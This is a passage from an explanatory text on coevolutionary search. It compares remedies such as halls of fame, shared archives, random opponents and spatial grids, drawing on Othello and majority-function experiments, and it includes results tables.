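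Within each round, the search sorted warriors into many groups by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best warrior in each group. When Kumar and colleagues kept only one warrior overall, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

Champions from different runs gradually came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. But if it continued, cross-tests between runs would become less informative, and an archive shared by several runs would add less variety.

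### Random opponents

Random opponents are easy to produce and don't depend on the history of any run, but they don't get better as the candidates improve.

Jaśkowski and colleagues measured the effect in Othello. Their players were very simple, with one weight for each of the 64 squares. They compared five training methods, with 120 runs of a million games each. The first column of scores shows how the final players did against random players, and the second shows how they did against players from the other four methods:

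| Opponents in training | Against random players | Against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Half random, half from a separate population of tests | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Half random, half from the same population | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Same population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate population of tests only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Training only against random players gave the best average against random players, but the second-worst result against the other methods. Jaśkowski and colleagues found that players trained this way did well against weak opponents but struggled against stronger ones. Among 500,000 random players, none averaged 80% against other random players, so a candidate in training almost never met a strong opponent.

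Mixing in random players improved both kinds of coevolution on both measures. The improvement against strong players is puzzling, because random players are too weak to teach much about beating strong ones. Jaśkowski and colleagues speculate that random players help prevent forgetting. Although the separate tests earned fitness for distinguishing between candidates, coevolution with these tests came last on both measures when no random players were added.

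### Populations spread over a grid

A population can also stay varied if its members compete only with their neighbors. A successful strategy then spreads slowly, and different strategies can survive in different places. Hillis evolved sorting networks this way, on a grid.

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, used a version of the majority-function problem with 149 cells instead of nine. They placed 900 rules and 900 starting patterns on a 30-by-30 grid, one of each per square. Each rule's score came from nine patterns, the one on its own square and the ones on the eight squares around it. A pattern gained fitness when the rule on its square misclassified it, and it gained more if it had a clear majority of 0s or 1s.

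In 86 of 100 runs, the search found rules with a sophisticated strategy that combines information from the whole row of cells. When Pagie and Mitchell replaced the evolving patterns with new random ones in each generation, this happened in only two runs. With random patterns, the search could succeed with a cruder strategy, which guesses the majority from a long block of equal cells. Evolving patterns soon contained misleading blocks, so the cruder rules began to fail.

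But the patterns also became unusual, and the rules adapted to them. In another version, only the share of 1s in each pattern evolved, and the program placed them at random. Only 23 of 100 runs found the sophisticated strategy, but the best rules using it were more accurate on typical hard patterns, averaging 0.80 instead of 0.76. A designer who can do many runs might prefer this version and keep the best result.

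All three versions used a grid, so the gap between 86 and two shows the value of evolving the tests, not of the grid. The evidence for the grid comes from an earlier experiment in which Pagie and Hogeweg continually shuffled individuals around it. The patterns then switched between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, while the rules switched between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Without shuffling, the cycling didn't last and good rules could evolve. In some cases, though, the grid preserved a wide variety of mediocre rules instead.

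### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in which failure they address and what they cost:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Less cycling and forgetting | Current opponents matter less as the run goes on |
| Shared archive | The same, with more varied opponents | Several populations to evolve |
| Generalist method | Less overspecialisation | Regular checks against the whole population |
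| Random opponents | Good average results | Little practice against strong opponents |
| Grid | Different strategies can coexist | Good strategies spread slowly, and mediocre ones may survive |

The extra computation can be small. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's version of the generalist method, 20 generations of training take 10 × 40 × 10 × 20 = 80,000 contests per side. Playing all 80 candidates against all 80 opponents and then rechecking the ten evolved candidates adds 7,200, or 9%. A hall of fame that draws ten opponents per candidate adds no contests, but more of the contests are against outdated opponents.

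Old opponents can sometimes help with a loss of gradient too. In the earlier example, the candidates worth 42, 46 and 50 all scored 0 once the tests worth 44 and 48 disappeared. An archive that stored those two tests could still rank the candidates correctly. If the candidates have become too good for the current tests, easier tests from the past won't help, and the search needs harder ones.

None of these remedies corrects wrong verdicts. If an archive stores a problem with a wrong answer, the program will reward the same mistake each time it reuses the problem, so problems still need an outside check before they enter the archive.
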